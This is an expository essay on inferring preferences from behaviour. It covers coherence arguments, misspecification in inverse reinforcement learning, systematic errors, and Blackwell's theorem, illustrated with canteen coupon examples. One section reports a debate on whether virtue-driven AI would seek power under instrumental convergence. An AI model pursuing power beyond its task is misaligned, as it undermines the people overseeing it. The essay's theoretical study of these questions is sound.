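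*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's objection in two premises. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising some utility function doesn't imply having a goal. One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. A utility function that assigns 1 to each twitch fits its behaviour perfectly, and there is no obvious way for a trader to exploit the robot. Shah grants that the axioms of expected utility are more restrictive if outcomes are snapshots of the world rather than whole histories, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function is limited to snapshots. He also expects that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually pursue goals, because such a function would have to be fairly simple.

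*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) argues that Shah is broadly correct but that the issue is more complex than he suggests. The *Comment* accepts that his argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between obeying the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and pursuing goals. Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that coherence still pushes agents towards goals.

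Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose argument Shah was criticising, answers that a strange preference for circular histories wouldn't survive the process that produces agents. If developers train an AI system by grading later results, strategies that go round in circles will get low grades, and natural selection has a similar effect on organisms. This is a good reason to expect goals in systems trained that way, but it relies on a premise about training, and Shah's complaint was that the theorems prove nothing about goals without some such premise. The premise can also fail. For example, schoolchildren in a pretend stock market might prefer making a share price read 666 to finishing with the most pretend money. A trader could easily profit from them, and they would soon run out of pretend money, but having it was never their goal.

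Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, concedes that utility theory rules out no policy, but he defends utility functions as a useful compression of behaviour. Listing someone's choice between every pair of 20 desserts takes 190 entries, while a utility function needs only 20 numbers, which also determine every choice between lotteries over the desserts. A utility function built to fit a policy saves nothing, because writing it down requires writing down the policy first. Demski argues that an observer who assumes simple goals and simple beliefs will make different predictions from one who assumes a simple policy. He expects the goals and beliefs to predict better when people face an unusual situation and have time to think. If the canteen closes, for example, knowing that Mira loves ice cream helps predict where she will go, but knowing that she takes the biscuit does not. He suspects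 that people would talk less about one another's goals if habits were enough to predict behaviour.

One objection is that people talked about goals long before utility theory existed. Another is that some conduct is easier to describe as a rule than as a goal. Suppose Jonas has to write down the freezer's temperature every hour. Rewarding him for each hour in which the log matches the thermometer doesn't capture this rule, because he could earn the reward by always writing −18 and adjusting the freezer to match. Demski accepts that simple policies are often the better description. He is also unsure what would show that highly capable agents have simple utility functions, since the usual coherence arguments don't.

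Even so, his version of the claim is more useful to an observer than the original, because it could turn out to be false. Every agent fits some utility function, but not every agent fits a short one that predicts what she does next. Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a penalty for complexity along these lines. But a short function can still contain a mistake, such as "a kulfi is worth a fifth of a biscuit".

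### Options as described, or real outcomes

When the canteen relabelled its kulfi as ice cream, Mira's two choices looked contradictory only to an observer who recorded outcomes. Whether she has a utility function also depends on the choice of domain. Suppose that her choices between lotteries, made while she still thinks kulfi is a pickle, imply utilities of 1 for "ice cream", 0.5 for "biscuit" and 0.1 for "kulfi".

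These numbers fit all her choices when assigned to the options as the menu describes them, and they include her mistake. Assigning them to real outcomes gives one dessert two utilities, 1 and 0.1, so no function fits. If the menu had only ever used the word "kulfi", the observer would have found one low number for the dessert and no inconsistency, so working with outcomes doesn't guarantee that the observer will detect a mistake.

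The short-sighted Mira has no false beliefs, but the observer faces the same dilemma with her. If rewards can depend on both states and actions, her policy maximises a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for walking, so her failure to look ahead counts as a preference for staying. If rewards depend on states alone, the only reward her policy maximises is a constant. The observer can find a utility function for every policy only by accepting a domain on which mistakes count as preferences, and may have to do without one if utility must be defined over real outcomes.

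A woman who looks ahead perfectly well but hates walking may follow exactly the same policy as one who is making a mistake, and no reward over states, apart from a constant, fits either of them. The lack of a non-constant reward that fits therefore doesn't show that an agent is making a mistake. To tell the two women apart, the observer has to know whether each cares about walking, and can't learn this from their behaviour because both stay where they are.

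## Random errors, ignorance and systematic errors

An agent can fail to make the best choice without misleading an observer about what she wants. Her errors are the differences between how she values options and what they are really worth to her. If these errors average out to zero, an observer who sees enough of her choices can usually work out her preferences. But if she always errs in the same direction, he will only become more confident in the wrong answer as he sees more choices.

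Suppose that after each lunch the canteen offers Mira either a small sum of cash or a coupon for an ice cream. She can't redeem the coupons until August. On her utility function, an ice cream is worth 1, the cash 0.6 and getting nothing 0. The observer knows what the cash is worth to her and wants to infer the value of the ice cream from how often she takes the coupon.

### Random errors

Say Mira knows that every coupon is good but is often distracted when she chooses. Boltzmann rationality is the usual behavioural model for such an agent, and with these two options it gives

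P(coupon) = exp(β × 1) / (exp(β × 1) + exp(β × 0.6)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4β)).

She takes the coupon 69% of the time at β = 2 and 98% of the time at β = 10. She would choose with the same probabilities if, before comparing the options, she added to each one's value an independent random amount from the same Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve). Her valuations would change from day to day, but on average she would still rate the coupon 0.4 above the cash.

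The observer can correct for this noise. The logarithm of the odds, 69 to 31, is 0.8, and dividing by β = 2 gives the gap of 0.4. More data helps him because the chance that Mira has taken the cash more often than the coupon falls from about 5% after 10 choices to below one in ten thousand after 100. If he wrongly assumes that β is 10, he will put the gap at 0.08 but still rank the coupon first. If he inferred all her preferences with the same wrong β, every gap would shrink by the same factor and no ranking would change.

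However, a correct average is not quite enough. Suppose Mira values a coupon at 0.5 on nine days out of ten and at 5.5 on the tenth. Her average valuation is 1, but she takes the cash nine times out of ten. The Boltzmann model excludes this case by giving the noise the same shape for every option.

### Ignorance that averages out

Jonas has the same tastes as Mira but works at another branch, where only 30% of the coupons are good. The rest have expired, and the dates have rubbed off. Jonas knows the 30% figure but can't tell which coupons are good, so he values each at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. He is right to prefer the cash. At β = 2 he takes the coupon with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.6)), or about 35%.

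Jonas misjudges every coupon. He values the good ones 0.7 too low and the bad ones 0.3 too high, but his average error over all the coupons he can't tell apart is 0.3 × (−0.7) + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. An observer who knows what Jonas knows will conclude that Jonas values a 30% chance of an ice cream at 0.3, and therefore an ice cream at 1.

Knowing more than Jonas can make an observer's inference worse. Suppose the observer can read the dates and assumes that Jonas can too. He sees Jonas turn down 65% of the good coupons and concludes that an ice cream is worth only 0.3 to him. Even calibrated ignorance can distort the inferred utility unless the observer describes the option as Jonas sees it.

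### The same mistake every time

At Mira's branch, every coupon is good, but somebody has told her that most of them have expired, and nothing corrects her until August. She thinks only 30% will work, so she values each at 0.3. At β = 2 she takes the coupon 35% of the time, as Jonas does. No statistical test could separate their records, because the probabilities behind them are the same even though the coupons are different.

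| Agent | Coupons that are good | Agent's average valuation | Average error | Takes the coupon at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira, distracted | 100% | 1 | 0 | 69% |
| Jonas, calibrated | 30% | 0.3 | 0 | 35% |
| Mira, misinformed | 100% | 0.3 | −0.7 | 35% |

An agent therefore makes no systematic errors if, across all the occasions she can't tell apart, the value she gives each option equals its real value to her on average. An equal shift for all the options would do no harm, since it wouldn't change her choices. The assumption of no systematic errors concerns both the agent and her surroundings, so nobody can check it by studying her choices alone.

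Now let the observer compare two hypotheses about the misinformed Mira: an ice cream is worth 1 to her, or it is worth 0.3. He knows that all the coupons are good and assumes that she knows it too. If an ice cream is worth 1, he expects her to take the coupon 69% of the time. If it is worth 0.3, he expects 35%. Each time she takes the cash, the odds move towards 0.3 by a factor of 0.646/0.310, or about 2.1. Each time she takes the coupon, they move back by a factor of about 1.9. Because she takes the cash more often, the average effect of one choice, in natural logarithms, is

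0.354 × ln(0.354/0.690) + 0.646 × ln(0.646/0.310) ≈ 0.24.

Each choice thus adds about 0.24 nats of evidence for the wrong value. (One nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.) After 10 choices the odds are typically about 11 to 1 in favour of the wrong value, and after 100 they are about 10^10 to 1. An observer who started with odds of a million to one in favour of the true value would typically lose that advantage within 60 choices. A less distracted Mira would mislead him faster, since at β = 10 each choice adds about 3.6 nats.

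Nothing in the record would make him suspicious, because Mira behaves exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts for someone who values ice cream at 0.3.

### Rational expectations

Economists often assume that people's errors about the future average out. Muth (1961) named this assumption in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*. By his definition, which Delcey quotes, rational expectations essentially match the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Delcey also cites a popular textbook by Frederic Mishkin, which equates them with the best forecast possible from the available information. People with rational expectations can still be wrong every time, as Jonas is about each coupon, but they couldn't have predicted the direction of their errors from the information they had.

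The assumption is most plausible where somebody can profit from other people's mistakes. Sargent describes the theory of efficient markets as one of its earliest and most striking applications. Investors search all the information they can find, including past price movements, for shares that will do better than average. If a pattern in prices is predictable, their trading tends to remove it. Nobody trades in Mira's coupons, so she can go on being wrong, which harms only her. If she could sell them, colleagues who knew that they were all good would bid against one another, and she would learn something from the rising price.

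DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, complained that economists were strangely vague about how people would come to hold rational expectations. Muth had assumed that good forecasting would help producers survive competition. DeCanio replied that whether competition drives out bad forecasters depends on how costly and difficult good forecasting is. The objection is stronger for everyday choices, such as what to eat for lunch, because competition doesn't remove people who forecast badly there.

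An observer who assumes that Mira has rational expectations will mistake her error for a preference. He knows that every coupon is good, so he must assume that she knows it too. Her beliefs are then fixed, and he can explain her refusals only by adjusting the value she places on the ice cream.

If he drops the assumption, he has two unknowns, the probability q that Mira gives to a coupon being good and her utility u for an ice cream. He can infer only that q × u = 0.3 from her choices. She might be certain that the coupons work and care little for ice cream (q = 1, u = 0.3), or think that half of them work and like it about as much as the cash (q = 0.5, u = 0.6), or think that 30% work and love it (q = 0.3, u = 1). Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, makes this point about economics in general, and adds that researchers commonly assume particular expectations to get an answer.

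Savage's method would separate q from u by offering Mira bets on whether a coupon works, but economists who study purchases or commuting can seldom offer bets. Manski recommends asking people for their subjective probabilities and using the answers to check or relax assumptions about what they expect. If Mira answers "30%", the observer can divide 0.3 by 0.3 and get the right value for ice cream. Caplin traces experiments on measuring beliefs back to 1950, and also notes that standard choice data can't distinguish between many modern theories of choice.

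Asking works here because Mira's mistake is a belief that she can report. It would not reveal a short horizon.

### How much error can the observer's model tolerate?

The observer also needs to know how wrong his behavioural model can be before it spoils the result. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exact conditions. They write g for the agent's actual planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, and f for the observer's model of it. The agent has a true reward function R\* and follows the policy g(R\*). The observer looks for a reward function R_H that gives the same policy under his model, so that f(R_H) = g(R\*). His model is robust to the agent's errors if every such R_H is close enough to R\*, whatever R\* is. The observer sees the whole policy, so the results apply to unlimited data.

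At Mira's counter, g turns the values 1 and 0.6 into a 35% chance of taking the coupon. The Boltzmann model f, with β = 2, produces the same 35% from the values 0.3 and 0.6. The observer therefore infers an R_H that ranks cash above ice cream.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for "close enough". The weaker standard requires R_H and R\* to have the same optimal policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The table gives their results for the three behavioural models that most IRL algorithms use.

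| Observer's model | Errors it tolerates if the optimal policies must be right | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as the agent takes the best actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

Random errors do so little damage because the conditions in the Boltzmann model's entry are loose. The agent's choices needn't follow the Boltzmann formula. For every reward function she might have, she must give every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability. At Mira's counter, taking the coupon 51% of the time would be enough, but 35% is not.

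A systematic error can pass this test in a particular case. If Mira undervalued coupons by 0.3 instead of 0.7, she would rate one at 0.7 and take it about 55% of the time, and the observer would correctly rank ice cream above cash. But if the cash were worth 0.8, the same bias would lead him to rank cash above ice cream. The guarantee has to cover both cases, so this bias doesn't qualify for it.

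The optimality model is fragile because it doesn't allow for degrees. The observer assumes that the agent is perfect, so he concludes that the coupon is better if she always takes it, that the cash is better if she always takes that, and that the two are equal if she is willing to take either. If her preferences lead to these patterns in any other way, he will reach a false conclusion for at least one reward function. Even with a perfect agent, he generally learns only which policies are best, not how the others compare.

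In the maximal causal entropy model, the agent maximises the sum of her rewards plus a bonus at each step for acting unpredictably. Skalse and Abate motivate the model with a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. A perfect planner might choose the faster route, but someone who knows that she makes mistakes might prefer the direct train because there is less to get wrong.

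The bonus can make her favour a worse destination. Suppose one counter offers only the coupon, worth 1, and another has three tills that each pay out the cash, worth 0.6. With a weight of 0.5 on randomness (β = 2), choosing freely among three tills adds a bonus of 0.5 × ln 3, or about 0.55. The second counter is then worth 1.15 to the agent, and she goes there 57% of the time. An observer who used the Boltzmann model would conclude that she preferred cash to ice cream. Two models that researchers treat as standard can thus imply different orders for an agent's preferences, even when neither the agent nor the observer has a false belief about the coupons.

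### Slightly wrong beliefs and discount factors

In a Markov decision process, Mira's mistake about the coupons is a mistake about transition probabilities. She thinks taking a coupon leads to an ice cream with probability 0.3, when the real probability is 1. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that none of the three standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the observer is wrong about the transition probabilities or the discount factor that the agent uses. They expected a small discrepancy to do little harm, but left the question for later work.

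*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found greater sensitivity than its authors had expected. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. Before comparing the functions, they remove everything that doesn't affect the ranking, including scale. The coupon mistake scores 1, since the observer infers the exact reverse of Mira's ranking. They prove that if the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities differ even slightly from the agent's, he can't be sure of getting within any distance below 0.5 of her true reward function, and they call a distance of 0.5 very large.

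Large rewards make such small differences matter. Suppose the canteen asks Mira for a deposit that costs her 100 today and brings her something worth 112 at the next step. If her discount factor is 0.90, the deal is worth −100 + 0.90 × 112 = 0.8, and she prefers it to the cash. If it is 0.89, the deal is worth −0.32, and she takes the cash. An observer who assumes 0.90 when her discount factor is 0.89 will rank the two options in the wrong order. Published estimates of people's discount factors differ by far more than 0.01.

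A small false belief can have the same effect. Suppose Mira believes that 99% of the coupons are good and that the other 1% set off an alarm. She would find the alarm so embarrassing that she gives it a utility of −100. She therefore values a coupon at 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 and nearly always chooses the cash if β is high. The observer knows that no coupon sets off an alarm. In his model, her fear of alarms can't affect her choice, so he concludes that she doesn't like ice cream.

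Skalse and Abate also proved that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to small changes in the observed policy. However, the errors that result can do very little harm. If an ice cream were worth 0.601 to Mira, she would take the coupon 50.05% of the time at β = 2, and if it were worth 0.599, she would take it 49.95% of the time. A tiny change in the observed policy could make the observer confuse the two cases and infer the reverse of her true ranking. On Skalse and Abate's measure, this is the largest possible error, the same as the coupon mistake, but Mira would lose only 0.001 by it, compared with 0.4 by the coupon mistake.

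They concede that their measure is demanding, and that restricting the reward functions considered might avoid some of the negative results. An observer who could rule out deposits of 100 and dreadful alarms would be safer, but he would have to be sure he hadn't also ruled out the agent's real preferences. They conclude that the results are a serious challenge to using IRL to find out what people want.

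### Average damage instead of worst cases

A failed guarantee shows that a small error can become a large one for some reward function, but not how often this happens. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, used simulations to measure the damage from one kind of error. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she doesn't notice a cheaper, fuller one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

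In the simulations, a person moved across a grid containing lava and a goal. She demonstrated the best path among those she considered, and a robot inferred her reward function while assuming that she had considered a different set of paths. Freedman and colleagues compared the robot's performance with how it would have performed if it had known which paths she considered. The median loss was zero in each class of error they tested, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't change enough to alter its behaviour. The average loss varied a lot, and was worst when each side considered paths that the other didn't and the person had overlooked the best one. In the extreme case, the path she demonstrates is the worst, under her true reward function, of those the robot thinks she considered, so the robot infers roughly the opposite of what she wants.

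They also proved that the expected loss is zero under a symmetry condition. The person must make the same choice from either set of options, and the robot must be as likely to mistake the smaller set for the larger as the reverse. Each case in which the wrong assumption does harm is then matched by one in which the robot does better than it would have with the right assumption. The observer's ignorance is calibrated here, and the resulting errors cancel for much the same reason as Jonas's do.

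A realistic bias is not symmetric in this way. In a further test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so she demonstrated a long path that crossed lava instead. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected the safe path. As a result, it badly misjudged what she wanted and performed much worse.

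### Experts who are slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper also gives an exact condition under which the Boltzmann model keeps the observer's inferred reward function within a given distance of the true one. The agent must behave just as the model predicts for somebody with a slightly different reward function. The observer can therefore tolerate a systematic error if it changes behaviour in the same way as a small difference in preferences would. Misinformed Mira also behaves just like somebody with a different reward function, but that function is very different from her own.

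Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from nearly the same condition and calculate the effect of the error. Their observer wants a reward function that will work in several environments and can choose where to watch an expert next. In a test with 100 random mazes, one version of their method for choosing needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as an observer who took the mazes in turn did with 100.

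Those experiments assume that the expert makes only random errors, at a rate the observer knows. In an appendix, Villin and colleagues allow for an expert who is slightly mistaken about the objective. They assume that a reward function close to the true one explains what she does in every environment. A machine that optimises the inferred reward function then falls short of the best possible performance by at most, roughly,

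(a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/number of demonstrations) + (the expert's own shortfall),

leaving aside constants and logarithms. Better-chosen environments make the first term shrink faster. The second term stays, however many demonstrations the observer collects.

The coupon mistake is too large to meet their conditions, but we can calculate the loss directly. Villin and colleagues measure performance as reward plus a bonus for randomness, weighted by 1/β. At β = 2, taking the coupon 69% of the time gives the best possible score, 1.19 per choice, while taking it 35% of the time gives 1.07. With unlimited data, the machine will copy Mira's 35% and lose 0.12 per choice, which is half of the 0.24 nats of evidence that each of her choices adds for the wrong value. For a single repeated choice, the evidence equals β times the loss, so at a given β, a mistake that lowers the agent's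 score more also convinces the observer of the wrong value faster.

Villin and colleagues also treat a wrong β as a misspecification, which need not contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that it does no harm. If the expert's β is 4 and the observer assumes 2, he infers rewards twice as large as the true ones but still ranks policies correctly by reward. However, the behaviour of the observer's machine also depends on how reward is balanced against randomness, and with doubled rewards it will act less randomly than it should by this measure of performance. For small errors in β the loss is small, because it grows with the square of the relative error.

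This result depends heavily on the assumption that one nearby reward function explains the expert's behaviour everywhere. Suppose the canteen puts up a notice that every coupon is good. Mira believes it, and she now takes the coupon 69% of the time instead of 35%. An observer who assumes she always knew the coupons were good has to assign ice cream a value of 0.3 to explain her choices before the notice and 1 to explain them after it.

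## Why a utility function inferred at one capability level fails at another

An observer who assumes that the misinformed Mira knows her coupons are good will infer that she values a coupon at 0.3 and the cash at 0.6. When she learns that the coupons are good, she starts taking them, so judged by the observer's utility function, she has become worse at getting what she wants. The online discussion of April 2025 started with a question about AI and arrived at a similar case.

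The question was whether an AI system that tries to embody virtues, such as being a good friend, would still try to gain power. Many AI safety researchers expect systems that pursue outcomes to do so because they accept instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues briefly for this thesis. Power and greater intelligence would both help with most goals. Virtue ethics starts from the character of the person who acts, so it is less obvious that a virtuous agent has a final goal that power would help it achieve.

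David Manheim thought this made no difference. He argued that anything that outputs decisions implies a utility function, so virtue ethics implies one too, and that its derivative with respect to intelligence is positive, meaning that a virtuous agent does better on its own function as it gets smarter. Another participant, tailcalled, replied that the methods for converting policies into utility functions assume no systematic errors, an assumption that doesn't seem compatible with varying the intelligence level.

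When Manheim asked why this happens, tailcalled answered with an example. Suppose virtue consists in seeking and eating ice cream. An agent doesn't realise that one of its options leads to ice cream, so it takes a sum of money too small to buy one. An observer measures the agent's utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. The agent doesn't account for the ice cream when it chooses the point at which it would switch between options, so the observer concludes that it finds money more virtuous. A smarter version of the agent goes for the ice cream and scores worse on the inferred function.

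Part of this argument appeared earlier in *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers*, an online essay about designing a safe AI. The essay considers a plan to find the simplest utility function that, combined with a mathematically ideal planner, explains what people do. It predicts that this function would contain people's biases, their inefficient use of evidence and their limited intelligence. An AI system that maximised the function would work to preserve all of these. tailcalled added the comparison between agents at different capability levels.

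### The argument and its proof

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The observer infers a function U from the weaker agent's policy, choosing U so that no other available policy does better on it.
2. The weaker agent makes a systematic error, so another available policy would serve its true utility function U\* better.
3. A more capable agent with the same U\* avoids the error and follows the better policy.
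4. The more capable agent therefore does better on U\* but no better on U.

Suppose for now that Mira is never distracted, so she always takes the option she rates higher. She believes that 30% of the coupons work, so she is indifferent between a coupon and a 30% chance of an ice cream, and the observer infers a utility of 0.3 for the coupon. While she is misinformed, she takes the cash, which is worth 0.6 on both the inferred and the true utility functions. Once she is correctly informed, she takes the coupon. Her utility then falls from 0.6 to 0.3 on the inferred function but rises from 0.6 to 1 on the true one.

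The general result takes one line to prove. Write Π for the set of policies that the observer compares, and V_U(π) for the expected utility, measured by U, of following the policy π. If the weaker agent's policy π₀ maximises U over Π, then by definition

V_U(π) ≤ V_U(π₀) for every π in Π.

If a smarter agent's policy is in Π, it can't score higher than π₀ on U, however smart the agent is. A different policy can match π₀'s score if U has several maximisers in Π, but if π₀ is the only one, any other policy in Π scores lower.

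The proof holds whether or not the agent makes errors. An agent that makes none can't improve on U within Π, but this isn't a problem because it already follows the best policy in the set. Errors create the conflict because they leave room to improve on U\* without improving on U. Any gain in U\* within a fixed set of policies therefore shows that U was wrong, which is useful to an observer who can watch agents at several capability levels.

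So tailcalled's wording needs a small correction. The built-to-fit function shows that an observer can convert any policy into a utility function without assuming anything about errors. The observer needs an assumption about errors to conclude that the function describes what the agent wants.

The proof also shows that Manheim was wrong on a side point in the discussion. Another participant objected that every decision-maker has a utility function only in a boring sense, and Manheim replied that this sense was enough for his purpose. But a function constructed to fit an agent's behaviour already gives that behaviour the maximum score. Greater intelligence can only leave that score unchanged or reduce it, so the derivative with respect to intelligence is zero or negative.

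Real agents rarely maximise anything exactly, and a distracted agent can still improve on U. At β = 2, misinformed Mira takes the coupon 35% of the time and scores 0.49 on the inferred function. If she stops being distracted but keeps her false belief, she takes the cash every time and her inferred score rises to 0.6. Her true utility falls from 0.74 to 0.6, because she only got an ice cream when she took the coupon by mistake. If she instead learns the truth but stays distracted, her inferred score falls to 0.39 and her true utility rises to 0.88. An observer who used the inferred function to track her progress would think she had improved in the first case and got worse in the second, when the opposite is true.

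### More options, better information and fewer mistakes

The proof compares policies within one fixed set. An agent can become more capable either by choosing a better policy from that set or by acquiring policies outside it, and whether its score on the inferred function can rise depends on which of these it does.

| Gain in capability | Score on the inferred function | True utility |
|---|---|---|
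| Misinformed Mira finds a second counter | 0.6 → 1.2 | 0.6 → 1.2 |
| Jonas learns to read the dates on coupons | 0.6 → 0.72 | 0.6 → 0.72 |
| Mira learns that the coupons are good | 0.6 → 0.3 | 0.6 → 1 |
| Mira learns about the coupons and the second counter | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.6 → 2 |
| Short-sighted Mira learns to plan ahead | 10 → 9 | 10 → 27 |

Mira discovers that the canteen makes the same offer again in the evening, at the second counter, and we can suppose that her utilities add up. Still misinformed, she takes the cash twice and doubles her score on both functions. The observer never compared policies that used two counters, so the proof doesn't apply.

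If she also learns that the coupons are good, she takes two of them. On the inferred function, the gain from the extra counter exactly cancels the loss from choosing coupons. With a third counter, her inferred score would rise to 0.9, even though the function still ranks coupons and cash in the wrong order. A score that rises with capability therefore doesn't prove that the observer inferred the right function. If the evening counter sold cake, the function would be undefined for it.

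Jonas gains information. Suppose a scanner lets him read the dates that have rubbed off. He then takes the coupon in the 30% of cases where it is good and the cash in the rest. This policy is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 on average. It depends on the date, so it wasn't available to him before.

David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that an improvement of this kind never hurts an agent who handles it properly. *The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026) uses a function v(p) to explain why. This function is the expected utility of the best action for an agent who gives probability p to one of two possible states. For Jonas, p is the probability that the coupon is good, and v(p) is p or 0.6, whichever is larger, so its graph is flat and then bends upwards. For any utility function, v is the highest of several straight lines, so it is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards.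 The scanner moves Jonas's probability from 0.3 to either 1 or 0, and the average of the new probabilities is still 0.3. For a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value at the average, so the information can't lower his expected utility.

*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) gives a short proof, for any number of states, that choosing an action after new information arrives does at least as well on average as choosing without it. Whatever the information turns out to be, the agent could still take any action that was available before, including the one that was best before.

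By Blackwell's theorem, one source of information is at least as valuable as another to every expected-utility maximiser, whatever her utilities and options, exactly when adding noise to the first can produce the second. A scanner that is right 90% of the time is more useful than one that is right 80% of the time, because reversing one in eight of its readings at random makes it equivalent to the worse scanner. Many pairs can't be ranked this way. Suppose one scanner accepts every good coupon but also half the bad ones, while another rejects every bad coupon but also half the good ones. Which is more useful depends on what the user has to gain and lose.

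These results apply to agents who maximise expected utility, draw the right conclusions from information and, as *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) points out, know how that information comes about. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example of an agent who draws the wrong conclusions. She can do nothing, or make a bet that wins 20 if a statement is true and loses 30 if it is false. She starts with a probability of 1/2, and should bet only if it rises above 3/5. A report will either rule the statement out or raise its probability to 9/16, so she should never bet. But she overreacts to a favourable report, raises her probability to 5/8 and bets, losing 1.875 on average. Favourable reports arrive eight times in nine, so access to the report lowers her expected payoff by about 1.67.

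An agent who reacts too little is safer. If she moves her probability only half as far as she should, a report never leaves her worse off than no report, but a detailed report can leave her worse off than a vague one. With Whitmeyer's numbers, she earns 5 on average from a report that leaves the correct probability at 0 or 3/4. She earns only 4.58 from a finer report that splits the favourable case into 5/8 and 7/8, because she wrongly passes up the bet at 5/8. Whitmeyer considers all rules that distort the correct probabilities in a fixed way, whatever the source of the information. Bayes' law, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is the only one under which extra information never harms the agent and can always help with some decision. So if an agent makes systematic errors in learning, more information can lower even its true utility.

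Mira's discovery that the coupons are good also looks like a gain in information, but whether it counts as one depends on the observer's model. Suppose he had allowed for the possibility that the coupons had expired, and had used Savage's bets to find that she gave this possibility a probability of 0.7. He would have inferred that an ice cream is worth 1 to her, and her score on his function would have risen from 0.6 to 1 when she learned the truth. If he instead assumes that she already knew the coupons were good, his model contains no false belief for the news to correct, and he sees her switch to something that, on his function, she likes half as much. A false belief therefore leads to the conflict only if the observer has left it out of his model.

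*Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* proposes a similar repair for biases in general. The observer gives the ideal planner every bias known to psychology and then infers the utility function again. An AI system that maximised the new function would behave like a person without those biases. Any bias the observer missed would remain in the function, and the essay warns that we might never remove it.

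The short-sighted Mira shows that false beliefs aren't the only problem. She knows what the parlour offers, but stays at the office because she looks only one step ahead. An observer who assumes that she plans perfectly might infer that both places are worth 1 an hour, which fits everything she does. If she learns to plan ahead, she will walk to the parlour. That raises her true utility from 10 to 27 but lowers her utility under the inferred function from 10 to 9, because the walk takes an hour and that function gives both places the same value. Blackwell's theorem doesn't help, because she wasn't missing any information.

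### Restricting the claim to sensible agents

Manheim accepted that a stupid and biased decision procedure might not know that intelligence would make it more virtuous. He said he had been wrong to state his claim unconditionally, and restricted it to procedures that are "not idiotic". He argued that a less stupid procedure wouldn't make the mistake about the ice cream and would value intelligence as it made itself smarter. According to tailcalled, this missed the point, which was about what an observer can infer, not what the agent knows.

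The restriction helps, but it has to exclude much more than idiocy. Mira had a good reason to distrust the coupons, because someone had told her that most had expired. For the claim to hold, Manheim would have to exclude every agent with a systematic error that the observer's model leaves out. Such an agent can still gain from new options and new information, as Jonas does.

Even for Jonas, the observer has to find the right function, not just one that fits. Suppose Jonas is never distracted and the observer has seen only that he always takes the cash. A value of 0.5 for an ice cream fits this record, because a 30% chance of one would be worth 0.15. When Jonas gets his scanner, he starts taking the good coupons, and on this function his average score falls from 0.6 to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. Jonas made no error before or after. The observer had too little evidence, and with the scanner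 Jonas made a kind of choice that the old record didn't cover.

Manheim also answered that virtue ethics doesn't treat virtue as something unknown that we have to infer from behaviour. The virtuous agent knows what virtue is and keeps re-evaluating whether its acts are virtuous in the present context, and intelligence helps it do so. If virtue is eating ice cream, for instance, a smart agent will obtain more of it and avoid making itself sick. This may well be true, and tailcalled didn't dispute that a smart agent would obtain more ice cream. But an agent that starts with a known standard doesn't need anybody to convert its policy into a utility function, so the argument now relies on that standard rather than on the claim that everything that outputs decisions has a utility function. Tailcalled had asked for exactly such a standard, a rule that turns intelligence into virtuous action as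 "choose whatever has the best expected consequences" turns it into the pursuit of outcomes, and complained that Manheim never gave one.

### Inferring the function from the smarter agent

An observer can get the right answer about coupons from Mira's informed choices, so they might infer her utility function from those and discard her earlier choices. Under that function, a coupon is worth 1 and the cash 0.6, and her score rises when she learns the truth, as it should.

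Philosophers have proposed something similar as an account of what is good for a person. Harsanyi's informed preferences are one version. Another, in Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), imagines giving an actual person, A, full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. In a passage quoted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of Railton's essays, the resulting person, A+, is asked which desires he would choose for the ordinary A, rather than which he has himself. This matters because A and A+ have different needs. A fully informed Mira doesn't need a menu with pictures, but she would want the Mira who thinks kulfi is a pickle to have one.

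Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommend theories of this kind as a promising basis for machines that act on people's behalf. But Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. One difficulty, which the philosopher Connie Rosati also raised, is that a person can't judge some lives from a description. To compare life as a nun with life as a soldier, she would have to know what each is like from the inside, but the character that lets her appreciate one may keep her from appreciating the other. It isn't clear that a single adviser could have all this knowledge and still be the same person.

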